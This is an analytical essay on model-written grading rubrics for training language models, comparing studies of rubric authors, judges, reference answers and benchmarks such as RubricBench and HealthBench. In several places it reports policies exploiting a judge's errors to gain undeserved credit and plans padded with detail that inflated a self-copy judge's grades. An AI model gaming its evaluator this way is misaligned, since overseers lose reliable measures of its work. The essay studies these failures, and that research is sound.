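For their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini write them for about 20,000 science questions. Each model saw the question and a reference answer, and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria per question. GPT-4o-mini then judged Qwen2.5-7B's answers during training. Results were best when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Compared with using a judge that gave such a score without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science.

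Gunjal and colleagues also tried judging every answer by whether it was correct, complete, concise and helpful. These fixed criteria did worse than rubrics written for each question. A criterion such as "the answer should be correct" doesn't help the judge decide what is correct, so a strong author who writes only criteria like this contributes almost nothing.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 held-out ones. The judge sees the reference answer in the direct-scoring condition that includes one, but only the rubric author sees it in the corresponding rubric condition.

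| Grading during training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Score guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric adds 8.1 points when no reference answer is available and 4.2 points when one is. Rubrics and reference answers therefore partly substitute for each other, as one would expect if both give the judge information about what a good answer contains. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses direct scoring with a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points.

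Training the model with physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8%, about the same as with model-written rubrics that used reference answers. Training it to imitate expert answers, without grading, led to only 20.4%. Expert knowledge was thus much more useful for grading the model's own attempts than as text to copy.

The HealthBench gains may overstate the benefit for two reasons. HealthBench grades with rubrics, so training on rubrics resembles the test. GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and the main tests, so a model that learned to exploit the judge's errors could have received some undeserved credit on the tests. Mahmoud and colleagues observed such exploitation with the same judge. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which avoids both problems because it only requires the right option.

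### Author strength and access to the answer

The rubrics that scored 35.9% came from an author that was more capable than the evaluated model and also had a trusted answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues separated the two advantages by having six models write rubrics without reference answers, with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy each time.

| Author | Saw a reference answer | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
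| o3-mini | yes | 35.9% |
| GPT-4o | no | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | no | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | no | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | no | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | no | 31.1% |

With o3-mini as the rubric author, access to the reference answer raised the score by 3.5 points, slightly more than the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst authors without access. Even the 7-billion-parameter author, the same size as the policy, produced a score 8 points above direct scoring. Most of the improvement over direct scoring in this experiment therefore did not require a stronger author.

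Gunjal and colleagues conclude that larger or more capable models generally write better rubrics. GPT-4o's lead supports this, but the rest of the table gives little support, since the 32-billion-parameter author ranked below the 7-billion-parameter one. Some of these differences may be noise, because rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers led to a score of 35.9% in this experiment and 37.2% in the one that removed parts of the rubric, although the two setups are described almost identically. If repeat runs can differ by more than a point, the order of the lower five authors is weak evidence of which model writes better rubrics.

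The experiment did not test a weak author with a reference answer. If Qwen-7B-Instruct had also reached about 36% with one, the author's own ability would hardly matter when a trusted answer exists. If it had stayed near 32%, turning an answer into good criteria would require a capable author. Clinicians vetted the ideal answers in HealthBench, so when o3-mini works from one of them, part of its lead over the policy comes from the clinicians' work rather than its own ability.

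### What a rubric does for weaker judges

A rubric should help weak judges most if a strong author has done the difficult thinking in advance. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training policies with model-written medical rubrics and judges of different sizes.

| Judge | With rubric | Direct score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
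| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

The weakest judge gained by far the most, and with a rubric it did better than the 14- and 32-billion-parameter judges. But the gains don't shrink steadily as judges get larger. The 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, while GPT-4o-mini, which did best with a rubric and almost tied for best without one, gained 2.6 points. The table is better evidence that a rubric can greatly improve a poor judge than it is for any general rule about judge size.

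In a second test, judges compared about 3,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, a clinician had approved one answer, and the other was a copy of it that OpenAI's o3 had made worse, for instance by removing a dose or a safety warning. Rubrics helped judges of every size to prefer the approved answer, and helped small judges most. Rubrics written with reference answers worked better than those written without, but this comparison may be unfair because the reference answer was probably the approved answer itself. The rubric author would then have written criteria from one of the two answers that the judge had to compare. This objection does not apply to the rubrics written without reference answers, which still beat direct scoring.

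### Why not let the author grade?

If the author is more capable than the judge and the developer trusts it, the obvious alternative is to have it grade every answer itself. The usual reason not to is cost. Let $A$ be the cost of having the author read and grade one answer, $W$ the cost of having it write a rubric, and $J$ the cost of having the judge check one criterion. For $n$ answers and $k$ criteria, the rubric is cheaper if

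$$W + nkJ < nA, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad n > \frac{W}{A - kJ} \quad \text{and} \quad A > kJ$$

Suppose that it costs 1 unit for the author to grade an answer directly, 2 units for it to write a rubric, and 0.05 units for each of the judge's seven checks per answer. Using the rubric is then cheaper than direct grading from the fourth answer onwards. For the 16 answers per question that Gunjal and colleagues sample in training, it costs 7.6 units, compared with 16 for direct grading. But if each check costs a seventh as much as grading an answer directly, the rubric never saves money. Checking all the criteria in one call would restore the saving but somewhat reduce accuracy, as Pan and colleagues found.

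One pass over the 20,166 medical questions, with 16 answers each, would require the author to grade about 323,000 answers, compared with writing 20,166 rubrics. A developer can also reuse the rubrics on later versions of the policy or on another company's model, and every answer is graded against the same written standard.

People can also inspect a rubric before anyone uses it. A doctor who reads that the answer must recommend about 150 mEq of bicarbonate can object to the figure. A direct score of 4 out of 10 gives the doctor much less to object to unless the grader also explains the score, and then the doctor has to read a separate explanation for every answer.

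The drawback is that the author never reads the answers. An answer might recommend a different first dose and justify it well by planning repeated blood tests. An author who read it could recognise it as a sound alternative, but a judge with a criterion about 150 mEq will probably fail it. The author may also not have foreseen a mistake, such as the full dose in the bicarbonate case.

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an author improves its rubrics by testing them on bad answers. A model first writes a rubric from the question alone. The same model, now instructed to attack the rubric, then writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a quality check confirms the flaw, the model repairs the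 rubric so that the answer loses marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one is known to be better, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics, and GPT-4.1-mini applied them.

| How the author wrote the rubric | Better answer preferred |
|---|---|
| From the question alone | 70.1% |
| Looking for loopholes, without writing out answers | 71.7% |
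| Writing out answers, without trying to exploit the rubric | 72.8% |
| Writing out answers that exploit the rubric | 77.1% |

With the same author and judge, working through concrete bad answers added 7 points. Imagining loopholes in the abstract added less than half as much, as did looking at ordinary answers. The gain from working through bad answers was largest on reasoning and mathematics questions, at about 13 points. On the reasoning questions, rubrics written from the question alone had scored 53.7%, little better than guessing.

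This recovers only part of the loss. The attacker can write only the bad answers it can come up with, and the quality check has to detect what is wrong with them. A stronger author has an advantage at both tasks, because it can probably produce most of the mistakes a weaker model would make. It would still miss habits peculiar to the evaluated model, which it could discover only from that model's real answers.

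Only one case in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues comes close to comparing a rubric with both baselines, the judge alone and the author grading directly. When GPT-4o-mini wrote rubrics before seeing any answers and then applied them, the policy reached 32.7%, compared with 23.9% when GPT-4o-mini scored answers directly. But the author and judge were equally capable, so this result does not settle the case where the author is stronger. Gunjal and colleagues report no run in which GPT-4o or o3-mini graded directly, and Yang and colleagues mainly compare different ways of writing rubrics. It is still unknown whether GPT-4o-mini grading with GPT-4o's rubric beats GPT-4o grading directly. Direct grading would be better only if GPT-4o gained more from reading the answers than it lost by having no criteria written in advance. The author could also write a rubric and apply it itself, but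 that would give up the cost saving.

### How training uses up the author's lead

An author's lead over the policy shrinks as training goes on. Gunjal and colleagues train with GRPO, in which the policy learns only from differences between the grades of answers to the same question. Early in training, some answers satisfy a given criterion and others don't, so the grades are informative. Once nearly all answers satisfy it, most of the remaining differences in grades may come from the judge's mistakes.

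A small calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers really satisfy a criterion and that the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not they do. The judge then passes a share $q = 0.05 + 0.9p$, and the proportion of the variance in its verdicts that reflects real differences between answers is

$$\frac{0.9^2 \, p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

This is 81% when half the answers satisfy the criterion, 45% when 95% of them do, and 14% when 99% do. It falls because the policy has already learned what it can from the criterion, not because the judge has become worse. Further training on the criterion increasingly rewards whatever happens to mislead the judge.

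An author that is still stronger than the policy can write a new rubric with harder criteria, aimed at the mistakes that remain. Once the policy has overtaken it, the author may have no harder criteria to offer, or may add false ones. Developers who write all their rubrics before training, as Gunjal and colleagues did, can't add harder criteria later and may not notice that the policy has overtaken the author. They would do better to compare the author with the current policy at intervals than to rely on a comparison made at the start.

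Fixed authors also fall behind as developers release new models. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gives some idea of how quickly this happens for one skill, designing experiments in AI research. A model plans experiments on a set problem, a separate coding model carries them out, and the score depends on how much computation the first model needs to match a human expert. A model that needs half as much as the expert has a multiplier of 2. Among frontier models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If skill at writing rubrics grew at the same rate, an author four times as good as today's best model would lose its lead in six months. However, performance measured by final scores on the same tasks doubles only every 14.6 months, and at that rate the same lead would last more than two years.

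No stronger model can write rubrics for the most capable models, so their developers can use an equal or weaker model, or people, who may still be better at the task.

### Does a more capable model judge better?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found little sign that each new model is better than the last at the difficult task of judging proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* does not test rubric writing, but an author that can't tell a promising proposal from a poor one is unlikely to write reliable criteria for separating them, so a newer model may not write better rubrics than its predecessor.

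The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident and gave the two proposals scores at least two points apart. Other researchers, who had not taken part in the same discussion, agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

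The 19 models tested scored between about 41% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason for longer. Baig and colleagues found that it was the only model that extra reasoning helped both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time.

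With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so TASTE cannot rank the models reliably, but it does show that none of them came close to the researchers' estimated 77%. TASTE also uses expert opinion as its standard, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Commenters on the forum LessWrong also objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. One reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web.

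TASTE also tests what happens when experts give a weaker judge their rubric. The models in the main test had the same instructions as the researchers, and most did better with them than without. They still fell far short of the researchers, partly because of a problem that applies to rubrics more widely. The instructions define a top score as comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher, and the models don't know enough about what such proposals are like to apply that definition. A clinician can write the correct dose into a rubric, but the researchers' instructions did not give the models their ability to judge proposals.

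The models also failed to follow a clear instruction. Both they and the researchers were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Yet when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on that question. Hiding the question from the judge worked better than telling it to ignore the question, raising accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs.

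In Sherburn's test of experiment design, by contrast, the best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best human attempt on each task, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the whole range favours the model. One likely reason for the difference from TASTE is that a model designing experiments sees the results and can correct its course, while a model judging a proposal has to predict whether the idea will work. A rubric author who writes before seeing any answers is in much the same position as the model judging a proposal.

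Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. As models become more capable, some kinds of judgement seem to improve much sooner than others, so the rubric author's lead over the evaluated model has to be established for each kind of criterion.

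People could therefore still write rubrics for even the strongest models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch's staff could presumably still write useful criteria for that work. For a study in political science, an experienced researcher might write the criteria about whether the question is worth asking and leave those about the study's design to a model.

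## Authors about as capable as the evaluated model

Developers who have no stronger model to write the rubric can use the evaluated model itself or another model of about the same ability. Such an author has little knowledge that the evaluated model lacks, so most of the gain has to come from writing the criteria down. Gunjal and colleagues obtained an 8-point gain with an author the same size as the policy, which is some evidence that this helps. However, a model may omit from a rubric the same things it omits from its answers.

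### What a peer can add and what it may omit

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A student who could not design a drug trial may still notice that someone else's has no control group. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, rely on this when they train a model to write research plans. They point out that researchers can often find a plan's weak points before anyone carries it out, and they argue that grading is even easier with a list of criteria.

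The advantage of having an answer to check belongs mainly to the judge, because the author usually writes the rubric before any answer exists. The author benefits instead from being able to name requirements one at a time, while an answer has to meet all of them together. A model may stop following a constraint halfway through a long plan and still copy that constraint into a rubric when it rereads the question.

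Goel and colleagues print a rubric for planning a system that improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. The first five of its ten criteria restate requirements from the task, such as full automation, and a peer of the evaluated model could have written them by reading the task carefully. The other five cover things the task does not mention, such as a rule for deciding when to stop revising. The rubric's author had read the published paper that solved the problem, and a peer without the paper might not have thought of these five.

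Writing the criteria before the answer is generated may also help. A fluent, confident answer may sway a judge's view of what the question required. Criteria written beforehand avoid this influence, even if the same model writes and applies them.

The case against peers rests on shared omissions. Suppose that a share $s$ of the evaluated model's flaws are slips, where it knew the requirement but failed to meet it. The rest are oversights, where the requirement never occurred to it. If the rubric covers a share $c_s$ of the slips and $c_o$ of the oversights, its overall coverage is

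$$c = s\,c_s + (1-s)\,c_o$$

In an invented example, half of a model's flaws are slips and half are oversights. The rubric it writes for itself covers 90% of the slips but only 20% of the oversights, or 55% of all flaws. If training then removes 80% of the slips, five in six of the remaining flaws are oversights, and coverage falls to about 32%. An equally capable model from another developer tends to overlook different things, so its rubric might cover 60% of the oversights as well as 90% of the slips. That rubric would cover 75% of the flaws before training and 65% of those that remain afterward.

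A peer is therefore more useful when it shares fewer blind spots with the evaluated model. A peer from a different developer may still share some, since Hasanbeig and colleagues found a mistake that all three of their model families made.

### The same judge with three rubrics

*RubricBench*, released in March 2026, tests how good models' own criteria are. It has 1,147 pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, covering general chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety. The judge has to pick the preferred answer in each pair, so guessing scores 50%. For each question, two annotators independently wrote rubrics without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them, usually into four to six yes-or-no criteria.

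Each judge then compared the same answers without a rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human one.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
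| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge gained from using its own rubric, but most gained only 2 to 5 points. Replacing that rubric with the human one added another 22 to 28 points. On these pairs, better criteria mattered more than a better judge, since GPT-4o-mini using the human criteria beat the far stronger Gemini-3-Pro using its own by 13 points.

A smaller experiment on 100 of the pairs also varied the judge, with people in one row and a Gemini model in the other.

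| Judge | Human rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubric moved accuracy by about 30 points, while changing the judge moved it by 7 to 9. People given Gemini's criteria did much worse than Gemini did with human criteria. Nobody tested people without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's criteria made them less accurate or just didn't help.

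The models' rubrics had plenty of criteria but missed many of the human ones. Five ways of generating rubrics reproduced between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, under a strict standard that counted two criteria as a match only if they would pass essentially the same answers. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. *RubricBench* calls these hallucinations, which is too harsh because a criterion can be sound even if the annotators did not list it, and the missing human criteria are a more serious problem.

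Extra computation did not help. Sampling 32 rubrics from GPT-4o-mini instead of 4 lowered its accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, and having models revise their own rubrics made almost no difference. By contrast, Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria, but only 58.0% with its own full rubric.

### A request that cannot be met

One case from the benchmark illustrates the effect a missing criterion can have. A user asks for Java code that converts database queries written in SQL into queries for MongoDB, and wants it "to handle all the cases". The annotators considered this unrealistic, so their criteria require an answer to point this out, state which queries it supports and provide working code for those.

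The model's rubric required complete coverage, just as the user had requested, but also a particular software library and programming pattern that the user had not asked for. One answer offered a partial converter and claimed that it handled everything. The other explained that full coverage was not feasible and handled a stated subset. The misleading answer was favoured under the model's rubric and the honest one under the human rubric.

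This is worse than low coverage, because the rubric's completeness criterion counted against the answer that admitted its limits, and no criterion penalized a false claim of completeness. A very careful judge might have noticed that the first answer did not cover all cases either, but it would then have failed both answers on completeness and still had no reason to prefer the honest one.

In a simpler case of the same kind, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human criteria require the answer to ask for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked. A model that does not notice the missing rate when it answers will probably not notice it when it writes the rubric, so this is an oversight in the sense used above. The annotators did not need to be better than the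 models at Java or arithmetic to see what was wrong with the requests.

A judge can misapply good criteria. In another comparison on the SQL request, a judge with the human rubric treated compiling as the central criterion, so it chose code that compiled but contained only comments where the conversion should have been. Such errors, along with real disagreement about which answer is better, help explain why accuracy levels off at about 85% even with human rubrics.

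### How much of the gap to believe

The pairs in *RubricBench* are harder than ordinary ones by design. To be included, a pair needed a question with several requirements, a rejected answer that looked better than the preferred one (for example, by being at least one and a half times as long), or faulty reasoning that the final answer did not reveal. This selection explains how GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 could do worse than chance without a rubric, and it means the gap of 22 to 28 points cannot be generalized to everyday grading. But it does not explain why the same judge does so much better on the same pairs with human criteria.

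A second objection is that the benchmark scores human rubrics against human preferences. Annotators may share tastes with the people whose preferences decided which answer was better, so some of the models' errors may only be differences of taste. Taste is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because the gap should then be much smaller for code than for chat, and for Gemini-3-Flash it is 29 points for code and 28 for chat.

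The wording of the instructions affects the rubrics a model writes. The main rubric-writing prompt specified a checklist for judging whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives". A model that follows this prompt will tend to write rubrics that reward compliance, even when the right response is to refuse or object. With rubrics from this prompt, Gemini-3-Flash scored 25.3% on the safety pairs, compared with 91.3% with human rubrics.

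*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reran the benchmark with a prompt that also asked for the most likely ways an answer could fail. Gemini-3-Flash's safety score with its own rubric doubled to 50.0%, but its overall score rose only from about 58% to 60.1%. The original prompt therefore accounts for a good part of the failure on safety but little of the failure in other areas.

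The rerun also casts doubt on the gain from self-written rubrics. Five judges averaged 57.4% without a rubric and 57.3% with their own. GPT-4o-mini fell from 56.1% to 51.8%, whereas in the original test it rose from 40.2% to 46.7%. The two tests used nearly the same prompt for judging without a rubric, so the 16-point difference between its scores without one is puzzling, and neither score is very reliable by itself. Writing criteria first can evidently make a good judge worse. On three broader benchmarks of agreement with human preferences, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own.

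Human criteria kept their advantage in the rerun, where they brought GPT-OSS-120B to 83.1%, close to the original 84.7%. Neither test included models released later in 2026, which may write better rubrics. However, GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the rerun, did no better with its own rubric (60.3%) than without one (61.1%).

### Recovering the accuracy of human rubrics

Sun and colleagues argue that models write poor criteria because they describe good answers in general, naming qualities such as clarity and completeness that two close answers will often share. Their method shows a model a preferred and a rejected answer and asks for criteria that tell the two apart. They applied it to 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and collected the results in a bank of about a thousand criteria.

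A small network then learns which criteria suit which questions. For a question $x$ and two answers $a$ and $b$, the method computes

$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x,a,b)$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the relevance of criterion $i$ to the question, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is the judge's verdict, which is positive if $a$ does better on that criterion and negative if $b$ does. The method picks $a$ if $F$ is positive. Training has three rounds, and after each of the first two, the model proposes new criteria for pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly or only barely correctly. These pairs correspond to the support vectors in a support vector machine, which give the method its name.

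GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on the benchmark when it used six criteria per question, chosen before the judge saw the answers. It had scored 59.0% with its own rubrics and 83.1% with human rubrics. The same model proposed and applied the criteria, so no stronger author was involved. It could evidently already phrase and apply useful criteria, but it lacked information about which ones people care about. The preference data supplied this information through 36,591 human judgements.

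It is less clear that the bank captures what makes an answer good. A single criterion per question already gives 81.5% accuracy, while six equally weighted criteria give only 64.3%. About a quarter of the benchmark's pairs concern code, and accuracy on them is 83.4%, even though criteria about code account for only 32 of some 45,700 selections on the benchmark. General criteria seem to account for nearly all of the accuracy, perhaps by picking up regularities in the kinds of answers people preferred. HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of the benchmark's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping texts, but the bank and the benchmark may still reflect the preferences of the same pool of annotators.

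The bank and the human rubrics also lead to different decisions on 26.8% of the pairs, and each is right on about half of those. In one case where only the human rubric succeeded, a user had pasted 29 unlabelled numbers. The bank scored a confident calculation higher, while the human rubric included a criterion for asking what the numbers meant. This resembles the case of the missing interest rate, so the bank matched the accuracy of human rubrics without filling one of the gaps that made human rubrics necessary.

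### A model graded by its own copy

Goel and colleagues train Qwen3-30B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, so the judge and the evaluated model start out equally capable. Another model, Llama-4-Maverick, writes the rubrics, and its advantage comes from a published paper, from which it extracts a research goal and the criteria. The judge sees these criteria, which are hidden from the evaluated model.

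For each of 100 machine learning goals, three human experts compared plans the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3 before training. They also rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. A model can therefore improve under its own judgement if the criteria come from a better-informed source.

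In smaller runs with a 4-billion-parameter policy, criteria drawn from the papers mattered more than a bigger judge. Claude 4 Sonnet measured the share of criteria that the policy's plans satisfied. Training with a copy of the policy as judge raised this share from 12.0% to 21.7%. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised it to 23.3%, but used twice as many training steps. After a change to the training algorithm, the share was 29.7% with criteria drawn from the papers and 20.9% when the judge had only seven general guidelines, such as "no overlooked flaws", which any model could have written for itself.

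Llama-4-Maverick also wrote a reference plan for each goal, given both the paper and the rubric. These plans satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria, fewer than the small policy's plans did after training. Goel and colleagues attribute this to vague summaries that omit important details. This supports the idea that naming requirements is easier than meeting them, since the criteria Llama-4-Maverick wrote helped train the policy to outperform it.

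Self-grading worked for only part of training. The copy's grades rose throughout, but from about step 120 Claude 4 Sonnet's grades no longer kept pace, and the researchers used the version from step 100. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the copy's grades. The two graders disagreed most clearly about cost and effort, with the copy rating the plans as more economical as training went on and Claude 4 Sonnet rating them as less economical.

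The experts reached a similar verdict to Claude's. Although they preferred the trained model overall, they judged its plan more feasible only 36% of the time. The rubric did include this requirement, since the general guidelines covered cost and effort, but the policy's plans neglected it and the policy's copy could not detect the failure. A stronger outside model revealed the problem here. Developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use, and Goel and colleagues say these developers would need human experts for this step.

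### Authors that learn alongside the policy

A rubric author about as capable as the evaluated model can be trained alongside it. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts the author and the evaluated model, or policy, from the same small model, Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, and gives each its own set of added weights so they can specialise. At every training step, the policy writes several answers, the author writes several rubrics from the question alone, and a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grades every answer with every rubric.

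The author earns rewards for rubrics that spread the answers' scores apart and for criteria that differ from one another. It also earns rewards for rubrics that resemble an existing rubric for the question, and for criteria that help the policy revise its answers to score better on that existing rubric. The last two rewards use the existing rubric as a source of outside knowledge. A variant without this source rewards revisions that score better on the author's own rubric.

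Ding and colleagues trained on questions from HealthBench. The table shows how the 4-billion-parameter policy did on the hard part of HealthBench, on other medical questions, and on FollowBench, which tests whether a model can follow several instructions at once.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | Other medical questions | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 23.8% | 45.7% | 38.8% |
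| Physicians' fixed rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| Peer author with anchor | 36.6% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Peer author without anchor | 34.0% | 41.7% | 34.5% |

The anchored peer's rubrics did better than the physicians' rubrics on every test. Without the anchor, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench but scored below its starting point on the other two tests. This pattern is typical when an evaluator drifts towards narrow criteria. Ding and colleagues warn that an author and a policy from the same base model may amplify each other's biases, and the results without the anchor give some support to this warning.

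The paper calls the variant without the anchor fully self-supervised. The small model writes the criteria, but DeepSeek-V3.2 still decides whether each answer meets them, and applying a criterion such as "the dosage is correct" depends on the judge's own knowledge. No run used the small model as its own judge, so the experiment does not show how much a peer author can achieve without a stronger judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 also graded the HealthBench tests, so a policy could have scored higher by learning that judge's errors.

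The generated rubrics may have beaten the physicians' rubrics for more than one reason. Ding and colleagues suggest that criteria from the same base model suit the policy better. Averaging the policy's grade over several generated rubrics may also have helped, since it smooths out the flaws of any single one. The trained rubric authors were still poor at telling close answers apart, and their rubrics led to only 51.9% and 52.4% accuracy on *RubricBench*, 2 or 3 points more than before training. An author's rubrics can therefore be useful on average for training a small policy and still fail on pairs where the answer that looks better is worse in substance.

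### Letting the author see the answers

The rubric authors considered so far wrote their criteria before seeing the answers to be judged. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) argues against this because, once nearly all of a policy's answers satisfy the obvious criteria, an author who cannot see those answers may miss the only distinctions that still matter for training.

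In this method, DynamicRubric, an author with 8 billion parameters reads eight answers from a policy of the same size and writes weighted criteria for that set. A frozen judge applies them. Part of the author's reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_m w_m\, \bar{v}_m (1-\bar{v}_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

where $w_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$ and $\bar{v}_m$ is the share of the answers that satisfy it. A criterion that half of them satisfy contributes most, and one that all or none satisfy contributes nothing. The reward would be the same if every verdict were reversed, so it encourages the author to separate the answers but not to put the better ones on top. A second reward covers this by applying the criteria to other answers whose ranking is already known.

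A stronger author, with 235 billion parameters, wrote fixed rubrics from the questions alone, while the 8-billion-parameter author wrote new ones for each set of answers. Policies trained with the small author's rubrics did better on all four tests of open-ended writing and conversation. On AlpacaEval 2, for instance, the policy won 67.1% of comparisons after training with the small author's rubrics, 58.5% after training with the large author's, and 38.5% before training. The ranking was the same when GPT-4.1 replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the grader. Tencent has since deployed a model trained this way in WeChat's search, after a test with real users showed more searches and more positive behaviour.

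Access to the answers was not enough by itself. The next table shows how often different judges preferred the right answer on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, when using rubrics from three authors who had all seen the answers.

| Judge | Untrained 8B author | Untrained 32B author | Trained 8B author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.7% | 38.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1% | 42.8% | 54.9% |
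| Qwen3-235B | 40.4% | 50.2% | 61.0% |

Ties count as errors, so some figures are far below 50%. A stronger judge helped every author, but training the author helped more. The trained author with the weakest judge beat its untrained version with the strongest judge on all six tests. Some of the improvement came from fewer ties. An author that received only the reward for separating answers averaged 56.9% over the six tests, compared with 58.1% with both rewards, so most of the improvement did not depend on the known rankings. This is among the better evidence that a peer of the evaluated model can improve as an author without much outside help.

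The small author saw the answers, was trained to write rubrics, and could adapt as the policy changed. The large author had none of these advantages, so the result doesn't show that the small author is better at the same task. Nobody ran the two experiments that would separate these causes, one where the trained small author writes rubrics before the answers exist and one where the large author reads the answers first.

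An author who sees the answers can also be influenced by them. In one example, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane, and the wrong one assumes that the storm makes about one full turn a minute. The two answers tie under the untrained author's criteria, which concern format and method. The trained author's rubric gives the correct answer 53 points and the wrong one 24. Its eight published criteria cover things like stating the values used and describing the storm as a disk, which the correct answer happened to do, but none covers whether the speed of rotation is plausible. A wrong answer that set out its assumptions equally well might have scored just as highly.

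When all the answers come from one policy, comparing them can also help an author find occasional slips, but it rarely reveals habitual oversights. If the policy makes a certain mistake half of the time, a set of eight independent answers will contain both good and bad examples in 99% of cases. This falls to 57% if the policy makes the mistake 90% of the time, and to 8% if it makes it 99% of the time. If all eight answers assume an interest rate that the user never gave, a criterion about asking for the rate earns no reward for separating them, and only an author who already knows to look for the missing rate is likely to write it.

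## Authors weaker than the evaluated model

When the author is less capable than the evaluated model, the model can give a better answer than the author imagined and earn no credit for it. It can also make mistakes that the author would not recognise, and the rubric will have no criterion for them.

Suppose the author of the bicarbonate rubric knows the formula but not that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. The rubric will require 780 mEq, so a model that recommends 150 mEq and explains why will lose the points for the dose and get none for the explanation. If the author instead knows about partial correction but not that bicarbonate lowers blood potassium, a model can get full marks even if it recommends 150 mEq for a patient whose potassium is already dangerously low.

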